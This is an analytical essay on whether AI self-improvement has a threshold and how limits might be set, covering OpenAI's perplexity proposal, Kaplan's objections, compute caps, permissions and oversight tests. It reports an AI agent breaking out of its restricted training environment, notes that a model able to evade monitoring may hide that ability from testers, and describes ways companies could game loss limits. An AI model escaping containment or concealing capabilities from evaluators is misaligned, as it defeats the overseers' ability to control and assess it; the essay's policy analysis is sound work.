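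These results mostly apply to the worst case or to finding perfect answers, as Walsh acknowledges. In the travelling salesman problem, a standard example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible routes, yet practical programs find very good routes through many thousands of cities. Walsh replies that such shortcuts have limits too, and that some problems will be too hard even for a superhuman machine. But people face the same hard problems, so a machine can surpass us just by using better shortcuts than ours. Chess programs, for example, play better than any person but still not perfectly.

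The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that superintelligence is impossible. He claimed that it would require a machine that can compute things no Turing machine can, and that ordinary computers could never create such a machine. Chalmers answered that Turing machines can support a wide range of intelligence, from mice to Einstein, and that Bringsjord gave no reason to think people are near the upper limit of what such machines can do.

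## What follows for warning signs and policy

If there is no single point at which machines surpass people and begin to improve at a runaway pace, nobody can wait for that point before acting. Some people find the absence of such a point reassuring because society should then have time to adapt. Others are alarmed that machines could gradually become very powerful without any event that prompts people to act.

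### Time to adapt, or no alarm bell

The absence of a threshold doesn't show that progress will be slow, so it can't support the reassuring conclusion on its own. METR's November estimate was that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold during the two years a law might take to pass, without any jump in the curve. In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued that an explosion may be the wrong way to think about AI. Even if he is right, legislators would still need to know how long they have to act.

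The alarming conclusion is also incomplete. Gradual progress does give warnings, but they are small and look alike. Suppose a company releases a slightly better model every three months. Each time, its managers can argue that the last model did no serious harm and that the new one is hardly different. The argument may be reasonable every time, yet after five years and twenty releases the company could have a system that nobody would have approved in one step. The small differences between models also make it hard for critics to explain why the company should stop at this one and not the next.

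Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He considers three predictions: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. He is broadly sympathetic to "responsible" sceptics, who accept what current systems can do but doubt these predictions. But he thinks their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

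Williams adds that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that their opponents may be right, and collective decisions should reflect this. The sceptics' forecasting record is one reason for caution. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

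I think Williams is right that a slower explosion would still matter enormously, but knowing where AI is heading, without knowing how fast, is a weak guide to policy. Someone who expects machines to take over AI research in two years may want emergency powers now, while someone who expects it in thirty may prefer to train inspectors and wait for better evidence.

Conditional promises are one way for these two people to agree. A company can commit in advance to a particular precaution if its models reach a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy points out that such "if-then commitments" are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. A sceptic who thinks the level is far away should expect the promise to restrict the company little for now. The commitment also addresses the managers' argument about small steps, because they must decide where to stop before they have a product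 to release. But it depends on accurate tests of what models can do, and somebody still has to choose the level.

### Could the "event horizon" claim be false?

Choosing a level would be pointless if AI had already passed the decisive one. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman interprets the event horizon as a point of no return, reached when a system can improve itself autonomously. He doubts that AI has reached it.

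If Altman meant autonomous self-improvement, the evidence is against him. More than a year later, Anthropic found that Claude did none of the company's measured research and development fully autonomously. Anthropic is only one company, but a leading one.

Vinge's event horizon was a limit on prediction, and on that reading forecasts can test the claim. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the year's best time horizon was close to the figure METR reported in November, though on different tasks. This suggests that people could still predict some way ahead after June 2025. But one good forecast over less than a year doesn't refute Vinge, who was concerned with the world after superhuman minds arrive.

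The claim is hardest to test if it means only that there is no way back. An astronaut who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the horizon, even though no later path leads out. The claim likewise concerns every possible future of AI, so no measurement made today could refute it. Even if governments stopped AI development for ten years, a defender could say that they had only delayed the takeoff. To make the claim testable, Altman would have to predict a specific result by a specific date, such as a doubling of world output within four years, completed before 2035.

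OpenAI's statements fit poorly with a point of no return. In 2023 Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might not work. In November 2026, however, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also reports that in September, by its own account, the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its restricted training environment. The pause shows that people can still choose what to build, though not that the whole industry could stop.

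### Natural thresholds and drawn lines

Some thresholds exist whether or not anyone has noticed them. Examples are the boiling point of water and the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, where each neutron leads to one new neutron on average. A scientist can be wrong about where such a threshold lies.

People set thresholds for practical purposes even when the underlying change is gradual. A car's braking distance grows smoothly, roughly with the square of its speed, so a limit of 48 or 53 kilometres an hour would protect pedestrians about as well as one of 50. Nobody suddenly matures at eighteen either, but abolishing the age of majority would be a mistake because courts and banks need a rule they can apply without examining every teenager's character.

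A limit could therefore still be justified even if the arguments against a single crossover point are right. But its defenders can't justify it by claiming to have discovered where machines become dangerous. They have to show that it serves its purpose better than a different limit, or no limit, would.

A line of this kind has to be measurable, so that both the company and an inspector can tell which side a model is on. It also has to resist gaming. Age is a crude measure of maturity, but it works partly because a sixteen-year-old can't become eighteen by trying. The line also needs a safety margin, because measurements are imperfect and people take time to react. Even a natural threshold needs one. US rules for storing reactor fuel generally require the neutron multiplication factor to stay at or below 0.95, although a chain reaction doesn't become self-sustaining until it reaches 1.

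In the debate about self-improvement, the closest thing to a threshold figure is r, the returns to research. Estimates of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, so no inspector could tell whether a company was above or below the threshold of 1. Policymakers need to use something easier to measure.

AI companies already set some thresholds for particular dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success. The test doesn't require deciding whether the model is more intelligent than a person, but it covers only dangers somebody has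 thought of.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman proposed a more general limit on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

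The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training; lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of data. If he is right, tracking that process should reveal more than tracking any particular skill.

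OpenAI published its own scores as logarithms, a form also known as pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

These differences are small in everyday terms. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37 per cent. At 0.76 the probability is about 47 per cent, and at 0.69 it would be about 50 per cent.

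OpenAI wants to limit how far models surpass people, which perplexity doesn't measure. Language models became better than people at predicting the next piece of text years ago, so a human score on that test would not mark the human level of anything else. The proposal's first threshold uses a more useful criterion, whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki also wants progress beyond each limit to wait for a better understanding of AI behaviour. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants companies to check one another's safety claims.

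In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that can be loosened is still a limit if the conditions for loosening it are strict. But the proposal as it stands forbids nothing because, as Constantin notes, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

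### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he argued that pretraining loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability:

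| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, so a limit could have treated them the same despite a difference of 22 points. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. In that time, AI reached gold-medal scores in mathematics and learned to do hours of skilled programming.

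Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code (Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*), while Anthropic uses different data and units. Kaplan says that only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not the heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A shared test would make the losses comparable, but a company that had seen the text could train on it. An independent body might therefore have to keep the text secret and run the test itself.

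A limit on loss would also give companies, which normally want their models to get good scores, a reason to want bad ones. Kaplan argues that changes to the training method can make the loss worse without making the model weaker, so companies could evade the limit and lose almost nothing. For example, a company might leave most programming text out of the first stage of training and teach programming in the second.

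The way a model divides text into units, called tokens, offers another loophole. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.8, for a total loss of 800. If the company switches to longer tokens, so that the same text has 800 tokens, and the model predicts the text as a whole equally well, the average rises to 1.0. A current model would then appear slightly worse than GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would close this loophole, but the one about training data would remain.

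A cap can also change what companies work on. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Companies could also look for better training methods while a cap is in place. If they used them all at once when the cap rose, a policy meant to keep progress gradual could produce a jump. Christiano had the same worry about people who refuse to use AI for AI research and later start.

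These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because loss falls when a company finds a more efficient pretraining method as well as when it buys more chips. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool. He would keep it and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

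The additional measures also have weaknesses. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from about 1.3 to 3, so a rule that allowed at most 2 would be unenforceable. A model's ability to evade monitoring is closer to what a safety rule should address, but a model that is good at evasion may also be good at hiding that ability from its testers.

### How large should the margin be?

A safety margin has to cover the largest likely error in the test and the largest likely step in capability from one model to the next, and both can be large. The software around GPT-6 Astra changed its score on the third ARC-AGI test by about 37 points. An inspector who used the weaker setup could approve a model that became much more capable once somebody wrote better software for it.

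For perplexity, the margin is especially hard to choose because nobody knows in advance which abilities come with which score. When OpenAI published its graph, Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted this. The mathematical results began at 0.76, and the top of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities is only 0.06 away. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08. Another improvement of that size could therefore take a company from the first level to the second in one generation, with no model in between to serve as a warning.

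Testing during training would help, since the company could stop partway through. But loss doesn't predict what reinforcement learning will add later, so the limit would have to allow for that too.

### Limits on computing power and permissions

Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence. The proposal Keep the Future Human suggests, as an example, limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. A company could train a very large model and use its output to teach a smaller one, which is called distillation. To close this loophole, the proposal counts the large model's training towards the smaller model's total.

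The counting rules also leave out trial models that developers discard. A company could therefore use enormous amounts of computing power to find an efficient method and then train its final model below the limit.

More efficient training methods also weaken a fixed limit on computing power every year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^27 operations after two years will match one that would have needed 9 × 10^27 at the start. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a tenth of a 10^27 limit, so it would have allowed them. A government would have to lower the limit regularly to keep its original effect.

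Luuk instead argues that governments and companies should mainly restrict what AI systems are permitted to do and which secrets they can reach, because intelligence has little effect on the world without access to it. In his simulation of digital research, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible steps required slow outside authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because the delay was the same for both.

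Permissions are fairly easy to check, and rules about them don't require identifying when a system reaches human level. But permissions protect people only if the system can't get around them. The OpenAI agent that escaped in September had been in a restricted environment, so limits on access can't fully replace limits on ability.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further and banning recursive self-improvement itself. The effect of such a ban would depend on how the law defined a process that has no sharp beginning.

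Klainerman lists systems that a broad definition might cover, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaZero, which learned by a fixed method that people designed. Another is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposed changes to algorithms, including some used to train its underlying language model. He considers none of them close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

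A law against AI that helps build better AI would cover AlphaEvolve and most of the work at leading companies, where AI already writes most of the code. It might also catch an engineer who asked a chatbot to fix one line of a training program. A law against AI that improves itself entirely without people would avoid this problem, but it would allow everything Anthropic was measured doing in August. The company could speed up its research tenfold and stay within the law as long as somebody approved each step.

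Legislators could instead prohibit AI from doing more than a certain share of the research. This limit resembles Bostrom's crossover and has the same difficulties, since the same company's share could be 26, 41 or 90 per cent depending on the measure. Companies could also easily evade it by assigning people to lead projects in name only.

Kaplan argues that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This draws the line at the loss of control, which is closer to the purpose of a ban than a limit on AI's share of the work. Such a rule would still need a test of oversight, because an engineer who has ten minutes to approve a thousand changes is formally in charge but can't review them. A law could require that reviewers understand a sample of the changes well enough to explain them, and that they have the power and time to stop the next training run. Inspectors could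 test this by planting faulty changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers caught 95 per cent one year and 60 per cent the next, the inspectors would have a reason to intervene, even if nobody could tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun.
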